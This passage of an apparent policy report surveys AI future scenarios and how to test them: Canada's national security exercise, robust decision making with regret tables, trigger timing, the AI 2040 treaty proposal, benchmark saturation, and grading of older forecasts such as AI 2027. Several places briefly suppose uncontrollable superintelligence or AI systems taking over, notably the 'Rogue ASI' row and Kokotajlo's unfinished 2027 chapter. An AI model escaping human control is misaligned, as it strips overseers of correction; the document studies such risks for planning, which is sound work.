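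The health department kept the three of the five 2026 scenarios in which AI becomes highly capable, because it wanted to know how the health system would use and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. Staff extended each scenario further into the future and examined its effects on patients, the workforce and the care system. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. The case study shows that a department found the scenarios usable, but it doesn't identify a decision that they changed.

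On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, organised a one-day scenario exercise in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the exercise's five scenarios for 2030 and a possible response to each.

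| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of human level | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
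| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The workshop report mainly recommends that governments start preparing now, including for the possibility that someone builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also recommends international cooperation, which is the response to three of the five scenarios. But the organisers chose the scenarios to show neglected security risks, and the three that call for cooperation all involve superintelligence. None of the five stops at roughly human-level AI, although the report lists that as a possible trajectory. The number of scenarios that share a response therefore depends more on how the organisers chose them than on how robust the response is. Not every participant necessarily endorses the report, and its recommendations are still far from a change in Canadian policy.

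### Looking for the plan that fails least badly

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a more systematic method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They called for plans that do reasonably well in a very wide range of futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one. The method, now known as robust decision making, works roughly like this:

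1. Choose a plan and a measure of success.
2. Use a computer model to run the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. Find out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those failures and run it again, until the remaining failures are ones the decision maker can accept.

In a company workshop, people write the scenarios first and test the plan afterwards. Here the testing comes first, and the important scenarios are the groups of futures in which the plan fails.

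A common way to compare plans is by regret, which is a plan's loss in a given future minus the loss of the best plan for that future. In the earlier invented example, the government could build the inspection agency in full now (act early), do nothing until the danger is obvious (wait), or start small and expand as evidence comes in (adapt in stages). The table gives invented losses, with the regret in brackets.

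| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 4 (4) | 3 (1) | 3 (0) | 4 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 10 (7) | 7 |
| Adapt in stages | 2 (2) | 3 (1) | 5 (2) | 2 |

Adapting has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best plan in any of the three scenarios. If take-off happens, the government would have done slightly better by acting early.

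If a team leaves out take-off, perhaps because it finds the scenario too far-fetched, waiting is the best plan in both remaining scenarios and has no regret. If the team leaves out slow progress instead, acting early has the lowest maximum regret, at 1, compared with 2 for adapting. The losses in each scenario haven't changed, so the choice of scenarios can settle the decision before anyone compares the plans. Leaving out the two scenarios with slower progress, as the health department did, makes sense for deciding how to govern capable AI, but it would bias a decision about how much to spend on preparing for it.

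Probabilities can also change the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, economists on average gave rapid progress a 14% chance. If their average probabilities apply to the three columns, waiting has the lowest expected loss, at 2.3, compared with 2.9 for adapting and 3.4 for acting early. If the chance of take-off rises while the other two chances stay in the same proportion to each other, adapting becomes the best plan at about 22% and acting early at about 31%. A planner who can't tell whether the chance of take-off is 15% or 30% therefore has a good reason to look at regret. Someone who is confident that it is 5% has much less reason to, and may reasonably accept a small chance of a large regret.

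The plan improves in the third and fourth steps of the method. Adapting has a loss of only 5 in a take-off, on the assumption that officials notice the take-off in time. If the warning comes late, the loss might be 9, a regret of 6, which is almost as bad as waiting. The government could revise the plan by passing the necessary law and training a core of inspectors in advance. Suppose this adds 0.5 to the loss in each of the three original scenarios but limits the loss after a late warning to 5.5. The largest regret is then 2.5, even if the warning comes late.

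Economists have models that can estimate how automation affects growth, but nobody has a reliable model of whether a treaty would survive or whether people would keep control of a superintelligence. This makes AI scenarios hard to simulate, and running a bad model ten thousand times can give a false impression of thoroughness.

Without a model, analysts have to reason through the futures themselves, and there are soon too many combinations to examine. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether EU competition law would work under different kinds of AI development. The study's five factors give 486 combinations, so Hua and Belfield mostly examined one factor at a time. This can miss effects that only appear in combination. For example, faster progress might be better if making AI safe turns out to be easy, even though slower progress may seem safer in general. Convergence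 Analysis also expects that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Planners then have to judge which scenarios are more likely, so robust methods reduce the need for forecasts but don't remove it.

### Signposts, triggers and time to act

A plan that adapts in stages needs signposts, and somebody has to decide beforehand which observation, called a trigger, will start the next stage. Sarma and colleagues give two examples in their RAND review: AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. They write that either one would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI arrives late. A government would still need to decide what action to take when that happens.

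Whether a trigger fires early enough depends on how long the response takes. The UK government, citing METR, says the time horizon of leading models at a 50% success rate rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months. Suppose ministers agree to set up the inspection agency when the time horizon reaches two working weeks, or 80 hours. They then need three months to confirm the measurement, six to agree on the details and twelve to hire and train staff, or 21 months in total. If the doubling continued at the same pace, the time horizon would grow 128-fold in that time. By the agency's first day, AI systems could complete projects that take a person about five years.

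To have the agency ready when models reached a two-week time horizon, ministers would have needed a trigger at about 38 minutes, which models passed around the start of 2025 on this trend. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and the UK government warns that time horizons come from structured tasks and don't directly measure messier work. But even if time horizons doubled only every seven months, the agency would still open late, when AI systems could do projects of about four months.

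A lower trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms. A government can tolerate the false alarms if its first response is cheap, such as drafting a law or training a few inspectors, and it keeps expensive measures for a later trigger. Sarma and colleagues also want monitoring to be much more frequent than an annual assessment and to combine several indicators, since each one can be misleading.

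AI companies can best measure whether the trigger for automated research has been met, but as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, they may not want to share results that could help competitors or attract regulation. The trigger may also come late, because AI systems that do half of the research could already be shortening the time left to respond. A trigger set at a smaller share of the research, and reported confidentially to a government, would probably be more useful, even though it would be weaker evidence of a take-off.

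Which evidence is worth waiting for before acting depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as lost jobs. Waiting for these effects works for unemployment benefits, which a government can expand quickly, but less well for training courses that take years, especially if job losses come as suddenly as they do from 2029 in "Transformation Economy".

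### *AI 2040*, a plan written as a story

The most ambitious normative scenario for AI so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish their AI research, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Regulators ban the most dangerous training methods, and private companies use the extra decade to work out how to make AI systems safe.

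The agreement doesn't depend on trust, because inspectors monitor data centres and each country gains the ability to destroy the other's AI computing power, knowing that it would lose its own in return. The scenario's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

The AI Futures Project recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would happen if it were adopted. Its case depends heavily on what it expects without the plan. It thinks companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years, that the winner of the race will have only a small lead and won't slow down voluntarily, and that people will then lose control. Even if the systems obeyed their makers, it expects a tiny group to end up with enormous power. Almost any workable treaty looks good compared with that future. Someone who expects ordinary regulation to prevent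 the worst outcomes will give much more weight to Plan A's drawbacks.

The AI Futures Project says that writing the story changed the plan. The group wanted the two countries to pause before either had an AI system that outperformed the best human programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they recommend governments do now. They call this kind of test "scenario scrutiny" and say that a policy should be able to succeed in at least one plausible story. They accept that passing the test isn't enough, because writers can become attached to their own story and readers can't see which parts the writers are sure of.

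Politics is the weakest part of the test. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if its authors assume the political change that the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and it stays in good shape for a decade. The plan can still be a reasonable recommendation, since even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth pursuing. But the low odds make the consequences of a failed attempt very important to anyone deciding whether to start.

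The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes, which is the most damaging criticism of the agreement itself. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The essay argues that countries sign agreements to get something better than this, and would be unlikely to give a rival so much power over their economies unless they got it. Nuclear deterrence also has a clear alarm because radar can detect missiles, while experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

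One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even a loose arrangement would be better than the current situation. This is a reasonable defence of the agreement once it exists, but it doesn't address the objection that governments might refuse to sign something so loose.

The essay also argues that China may not want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity production, so Chinese leaders may not expect to fall behind. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but both countries have to want it at the same time, and a change in the lead makes one keener and the other less so. The deal is easiest to imagine if neither side knows who is ahead,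 or if both fear losing control of AI more than losing to each other.

A third objection concerns surveillance. By the essay's figures, only about 0.1% of the permitted computing power would come with even a partial guarantee that companies don't store what users type. The author conceded that the plan would still work if a much larger share were private and without the ban on new downloadable models, but also argued that surveillance would be worse under most rival plans.

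Séb Krier, who worked for the UK government in 2018, says that scenarios like Plan A mix description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail creates a false sense of coherence. He also thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* admits that the scenario should have separated description from recommendation better, but replies that the plan allows ten more years of trial and error than a race would. That reply is convincing if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but much weaker if it would have taken until 2040 anyway.

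A government can adopt parts of Plan A without accepting all of it. Technology for verifying what happens in data centres would also help with a narrower treaty, and it takes years to develop, so there is a good case for starting before anyone has agreed to a deal. The essay that criticises the agreement supports two other parts of the plan, which a country could begin without waiting for China: letting outsiders see how companies train their systems, and limiting how far companies' internal models can get ahead of the ones the public can use.

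## How can an AI scenario be written so that it can be checked?

A government that plans around a scenario will want to know a few years later whether events still match it. It can't tell when the scenario fits almost any outcome. Writers therefore have to decide, as they write, which sentences are claims and what would count against them.

A single narrative such as *AI 2027* makes claims about what will happen and when. Most scenarios also make causal claims ("if A happens, B follows"). A set of scenarios also claims, usually implicitly, that the real outcome will fall within the range it covers. These three kinds of claim need different tests, because a set can include the real outcome even if every scenario in it is wrong about the causes.

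### Sets that can hardly fail

The UK government says the real future "will include elements from each scenario" in its 2026 set and could move from one scenario into another. This is sensible advice to readers who might otherwise pick a favourite story, but it rules out very little, because almost any mixture of outcomes would fit. For example, it would be right if by 2030 AI had displaced many office workers, open models had nearly caught up with closed ones, and allied countries shared safety standards, since each of these comes from a different scenario.

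The set's scales don't help much either. Each axis runs from 1 to 5, but the descriptions at each end contain no numbers. At the top of the security axis, for example, malfunctions and malicious use are "less frequent and severe". Two careful people could look at the same evidence in 2030, and one could score it 2 and the other 4.

Some of the content could still be proved wrong. Even in the two scenarios with the slowest progress, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and progress slows only after 2028. If progress stalled in 2027 and people still wrote a third of all code in 2030, none of the scenarios would have covered that outcome. One of the government's key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI will probably stay highly concentrated. That finding would be wrong if the government's own "Open Frontier" scenario, which has many competitors, came true.

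A scenario can be tested if it gives a measurable range for each axis and states how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. With six axes and an 80% chance for each, about one miss is expected. If the axes were independent, three or more misses would happen only about one time in ten, so that result would count against the forecasts. The scenario should also include the range that a simple extrapolation would give, for comparison.

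### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

By 2030 in "Augmented Growth", AI can automate most tasks that a remote worker could perform. "Most tasks" might mean most kinds of task or most working hours, and "can automate" doesn't specify the cost or the error rate. A checkable version needs the five parts below, which are shown with invented answers.

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of 500 remote freelance jobs, all paid for by real clients in 2026, that an AI system completes without help and for no more than the original fee |
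| Threshold | At least 60% |
| Date | Using a system on sale by 31 December 2030 |
| Source | A yearly test by an organisation that takes no money from AI companies |
| Who decides | Three experienced buyers of such work, by majority, without knowing whether a person or an AI system did it |

The new sentence is narrower than the old one because freelance jobs leave out much of what employees do, such as remembering what a client wanted last year. The author can keep the broad sentence in the story and offer the narrow one as evidence for it.

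Who judges the outcome matters because people can read the same description very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is supposed to judge at the end of 2030 whether AI progress best matches a slow, moderate or rapid description. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow description amounts to AGI or nearly so. A survey co-author replied that some people thought AI had already reached the level described in the slow scenario. If readers disagree this much about the present, a vote in 2030 will partly measure how voters interpret the descriptions.

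### Three definitions and their loopholes

The Centre for Future Generations defines its nine factors more precisely than most scenario authors do, but someone determined to win an argument could still find a loophole in each of the following three definitions.

**Automated AI research** is defined as AI agents being able to speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not companies use them this way. The definition has no baseline for the speed-up, which could be research without any AI or research with the tools of 2024. Because the ability need not be in use, a company could also claim to have it without showing faster progress, and outsiders could not prove the claim wrong. A better version would require an outside evaluator to estimate the speed-up over six months of actual work, compared with the same staff and chips using the AI tools of a named year.

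**Powerful open models** exist, under this definition, when anyone can download the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. This can be hard to check because companies don't always publish the figure, and it is unclear whether the total includes the computation used to train an earlier model that the new one builds on. An inefficient model could also pass the threshold while a more efficient and more dangerous one stays below it. The threshold becomes outdated quickly, too. Under the Centre's own growth assumptions, the largest training run passes 10²⁷ operations in 2025 even in the slowest scenario, and in the fastest it is more than a hundred times larger by 2030. Adding a test of ability, such as how far the model trails the best closed one, would keep "powerful" meaningful.

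**An international agreement.** The claim is that at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, will establish a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. If the EU's 27 members count separately, the US, the EU and China are enough to reach 20. The claim could also come true with a threshold so high that nobody would reach it for decades. A strict treaty between only the US and China would not count, though it might matter more than a weak one with 50 members. The author could close most of these gaps by counting the EU once, requiring the agreement to be in force, and requiring that it stop at least one training run that a company could otherwise afford, but would need a separate claim to cover the two-country treaty.

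### Checking "if A, then B"

The Centre also writes that the spread of powerful open models "will radically increase the probability of large-scale misuse". If no such model appears, the claim is untested and a grader shouldn't count it as right. If one does, the grader needs to know what "radically" means.

Suppose the claim means that open models raise the chance of a disaster from 5% to 20% a year. The probability of three years without one would then be 51% if the claim is right and 86% if open models make no difference, so three such years would favour the sceptic by only 1.7 to 1. The Centre sets a very high threshold for large-scale misuse, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the author believes that open models also make attacks that cause $1 billion in damage more common, counting those would give more evidence sooner.

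A causal claim also needs to state what would have happened without the cause. The Centre defines job loss as American unemployment at least 5 percentage points above the baseline because of AI, but doesn't give the baseline. Unemployment of 9% would meet that threshold if the baseline were 4%, but not if it were 5%. Asking for forecasts under different conditions helps, but the Forecasting Research Institute says this only partly shows how much risk rapid progress adds. For example, worlds with rapid progress may also have more international rivalry, which could cause some of the harm.

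### Why measures of AI wear out

A claim about a benchmark score in 2030 assumes that the benchmark will still be informative then. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, meaning the best models' scores were too close together and too near the apparent ceiling to tell the models apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

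Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the noise to be expected in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on an invented test with 400 questions, and the fifth-best scores 88%. The researchers estimate the noise using the square root of the number of questions, here 20, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. This gives R = 0.42 and S = 0.84, which they call high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives R = 1.9 and S = 0.03, which is low. The choice has little effect on how benchmarks rank against each other, but it often changes their saturation label. A scenario that relies on a benchmark "until it saturates" should therefore specify the formula.

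Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test data private did not protect benchmarks from saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. They also found that benchmarks curated by experts were less prone to saturation.

A claim about a model's time horizon can go from false to true just because the test changed. In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The choice of tasks also matters within one version of the test. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about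 15% of the total, cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, though the high scores on those tasks seem legitimate.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the larger set of tasks was nearly saturated within weeks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives Opus 4.6's time horizon as 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The inspection agency in the earlier example was to start work when the time horizon reached 80 hours, so it would need a different test.

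Forecasts can become outdated as quickly as the tests. One group of researchers, using data up to April 2026, predicted that by 2028 AI models would be able to do seven-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes this way. A precise figure is hard to give because the model has nearly reached the maximum score on the researchers' tests.

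Companies control much of the remaining evidence. Epoch AI's analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey describes a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework in April, so the question had no answer. Another question was about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems. It resolved at 1.13, based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. Outsiders know even less about models that companies use only internally.

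### Claims that outlast their benchmarks

The simplest protection against a failed indicator is to tie each important claim to several indicators that are unlikely to fail together. Three coding benchmarks would not be enough, because they would probably saturate at about the same time. For a claim that AI research will speed up, an author could use company records, a trial in which researchers work with and without the newest AI systems, and a private benchmark, and count the claim as true if two of the three support it.

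A scenario also needs indicators of effect alongside indicators of ability. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for RE-Bench was 1.1, almost exactly right. But the same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A score of 1.13 on RE-Bench, where 1 represents strong human performance, does not prove that AI can do AI research. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's problems are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and few tasks running at once. The Centre for Future Generations uses RE-Bench as its proxy for automated research.

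A replacement rule should cover when to drop a benchmark, who picks the next one, and how to convert the threshold. Several models should have scores on both the old and new tests. If the old threshold was 80%, and models that score about 80% on the old test score about 45% on the new one, the new threshold is 45%. Without this rule, the author can choose the replacement after seeing which one makes the scenario look better. Sarma and colleagues recommend evaluation programmes outside the leading AI companies that release new questions every month and keep some tests secret, which would make good replacements easier to find.

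The graders should be people who neither wrote the scenario nor work for the companies it describes. At least two should grade each claim separately and publish their disagreements. They should be able to answer "cannot tell", and the author should report how often they do, because leaving those claims out of the results can make a vague scenario look accurate. When the evidence is inside a company, an evaluator with confidential access could grade the claim, or the graders could return to it two years later, after more facts have come out.

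### From scenarios to clusters of questions

When a scenario is too broad to grade directly, authors can use the clusters of short-term questions that Tetlock proposed. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) tried this in *Future Indices* at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their three scenarios for 2025 differed in whether US-China tensions rose and whether the American AI industry boomed. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and each predictor into metrics, such as trade between the two countries. Then they asked a crowd to forecast each metric.

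The crowd forecast $505 billion in trade for 2021, $142 billion below a projection of the past trend. Page and colleagues divided this gap by the width of the projection's confidence interval, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9. Across four metrics of tension, the average departure was 0.6. This score measures how far the forecasts depart from past trends, not how tense relations are, so relations that kept worsening at their old rate would score zero.

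Page and colleagues judged the two scenarios with rising tensions most likely. But by far the largest departure, 5.2, was for remote jobs in software engineering, and it pointed to the third scenario, "Virtually Integrated", with falling tensions and a booming industry. A simple average of each scenario's predictors would put that scenario first, at about 0.9, with the other two at 0.3 and −0.9. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate such a total because it would magnify errors in how they had selected and weighted the predictors. That is a fair reason, but it left the conclusion dependent on judgement. Authors who use this method should set the weights before they see any forecasts.

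Choosing good questions is itself difficult. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which events would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact thresholds. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

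A question is informative if its answer is likely to change people's beliefs. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10%. An event with a 1% chance of happening would raise this to 60%, and its absence would barely lower it, so the expected change is about 1 percentage point. Another event has a 40% chance, and would move the risk to 16% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't, an expected change of 4.8 points. The second question is better, although its possible result is less dramatic. (The figures are invented.)

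By a similar measure, the interview questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. But only eight forecasters supplied the ratings, and they were predicting how their own beliefs would change. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether people change their minds as they expected.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a newer method from RAND and Metaculus that also selects questions by how informative they are. The method then feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios, and planners reconsider a scenario when a question resolves unexpectedly. In *Forecast AI 2027*, Metaculus also presents a series of questions it built from the milestones in *AI 2027*.

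Someone has to maintain and grade a scenario's questions for as long as the scenario runs. CSET's project became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed after publishing 409 questions and scoring 298. A scenario for 2040 should name a second organisation to take over the grading if the first shuts down.

### Scoring the probabilities

Once the possible outcomes have probabilities, a scoring rule can grade them. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and the others as 0. Suppose an author gives slow, moderate and rapid progress 50%, 30% and 20%, and progress turns out to be rapid. The score is

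(0.5 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.98.

Lower scores are better. Giving all three outcomes equal probabilities would have scored 0.67, so the author did worse than someone with no opinion. If progress had been slow, the author would have scored 0.38. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. An author who believes the original figures but claims to be certain of slow progress can expect a score of 1.0, compared with 0.62 for reporting them honestly.

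A single result is weak evidence of the author's skill. Even if the 50%, 30% and 20% are exactly right, they score only about 0.05 better than equal probabilities on average. Distinguishing that advantage clearly from luck would take about 115 independent questions of this kind. The dated claims in a single narrative are far from independent, since one delay in building data centres could delay twenty of the predicted events.

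The Brier score also doesn't account for the order of the outcomes. If progress is rapid, an author who said 70% slow and 10% moderate scores the same as one who said 10% slow and 70% moderate, although the second was closer. A variant called the ranked probability score, which uses running totals of the probabilities, gives the second author a better score (0.65, compared with 1.13 for the first; lower is better).

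Whichever scoring rule the graders use, they need a baseline to compare the score with. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ranked its forecasters by their scores relative to others. For a scenario, the baseline could be a simple extrapolation of existing trends, written down on the day the scenario appears. Someone other than the author should also choose some of the claims to grade, because the author may offer only safe ones.

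### Warnings that people heed

Publishing a scenario can change what happens. If a scenario warns of an attack on a power grid and the grid's operators fix their systems, the attack may never come, and the warning will look false. But an author whose warning was wrong can also say that people listened. The UK government's finding that AI could cause serious harm "without government intervention" has this problem, because almost any later policy could get the credit if the harm doesn't happen.

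A scenario that warns of a harm is easier to check if its author states in advance how likely the harm is with and without action, and which actions count. For example, an author might give a 30% chance of a major grid attack by 2030 if nothing changes, and 10% if at least four fifths of operators have used AI to search their systems for flaws by the end of 2028. If the operators do this and no attack comes, the result fits the author's forecast almost as well as that of a sceptic who put the chance at 2% either way. The author should therefore also forecast something the operators' work won't affect, such as whether AI systems will be able to break into a replica of today's grid controls by 2028. If they can't, the warning was probably exaggerated, whether or not anyone acted on it.

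A scenario can also help make itself true. A government that reads about a rival's secret AI project may start one of its own, and the rival may respond. The author would then seem to have foreseen a race that the scenario helped start. Authors can't easily measure this influence, but they can record what each government had already announced or funded when the scenario came out.

Naming an indicator can change its value. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and Page and colleagues worry that forecasters might distort their answers to promote a policy. To guard against this, an author can give some of the indicators to the graders in a sealed, dated file and publish them only after grading.

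## How have AI scenarios published since 2021 held up?

The best-known AI scenarios published since 2021 have predicted the technology more accurately than its effects on society, and many of their errors are about when things would happen. Their boldest claims, about AI systems that take over AI research, are only now becoming testable.

### The story from 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described the future of AI one year at a time. He described 2022, assumed those events had happened when he described 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He published the scenario more than a year before ChatGPT came out and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

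The table lists its main claims. The outcomes draw on *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an outsider's grading, and on Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo reviewed his own claims.

| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
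| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue recovers this in about a year | Largely right |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Disputed |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong. The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
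| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and the internet splits into separate political territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, though the other players didn't know they were facing an AI |
| 2025 | Companies let models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Right |
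| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low. More than a billion people use AI |
| 2026 | Assistants play video games with their users | Wrong |

The outside grader split the text for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (These counts are sums of the yearly figures, because the printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) Seven of the 9 predictions for 2022 were fully right, but only 7 of the 16 for 2024 were. Claims about technology generally did better than claims about society.

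This is impressive for a story written in 2021, but the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Every prediction counts equally, so "The hype is building" has as much weight as a figure for computing power.

Some of the grades could easily have gone the other way. In the story, the largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the grader ranked this among the most impressive predictions. But the Centre for Future Generations estimates that the largest run that year used about nine times as many. The grader also marked the claim that excitement about AI would fade in 2024 as wrong, but a reader who commented on the grading thought the claim was exactly right.

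Kokotajlo sometimes correctly predicted a development but was wrong about how it would happen. He expected AI agents to come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies instead trained the models on problems in mathematics, coding and web research. The mistake would not have mattered to someone who only needed to know that useful agents were a few years away.

The story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, by 2026 most people stay inside one of four internets, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that nobody outside the networks of fake accounts can measure those networks' effect well.

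Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The reputation of Kokotajlo's 2021 story is probably due in part to selection, since people have more reason to reread an old forecast that did well. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who saw its errors as a sign of bad judgement to show a story from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair reply to critics, but there is still no baseline for comparison, such as a story that simply extended the trends in model size, cost and revenue.

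The published story also stops just before the part most readers would have found hardest to believe. Kokotajlo later explained that AI systems took over in his unfinished chapter for 2027. He thought many readers had found the earlier chapters about right even though they expected nothing like a takeover for 20 years. The story's good record up to 2026 is therefore consistent with both his forecast and much slower ones, just as data up to 2020 could not confirm the collapse in *The Limits to Growth*.

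### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a 165-page essay that predicts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an AI race between the United States and China. It is more an argument than a story, but it makes enough specific claims to grade. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

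The predictions about AI's growing abilities, the pace of scaling and capital spending are on track. The predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government-led project to build it are still open. The prediction that open models would fade was wrong, since the best Chinese ones were only about three to six months behind the leading closed models. Although this was only one of eight predictions, the error is serious because Aschenbrenner's plan for staying ahead of China depends on American companies keeping their best methods secret.

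AI did much of this grading. For *How did Leopold do*, Harris (2026) asked Claude in March to check the essay's main claims, and credits it with the substantive analysis. The scorecard estimates that AI generated more than 30% of its text. The person who graded *What 2026 looks like* also had an older model, o3-mini, grade it. The model's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a 0-to-2 scale, and it graded a prediction for 2030 as if that year had already passed. It couldn't search the web, which explains part of the gap, and newer models would probably do better.

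### *AI 2027* and its first grades

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and their co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They based it on extrapolated trends, war games and expert feedback, and again worked forward one period at a time. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

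In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the start of 2026. They turned each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means the quantity has advanced as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
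| Annualised revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

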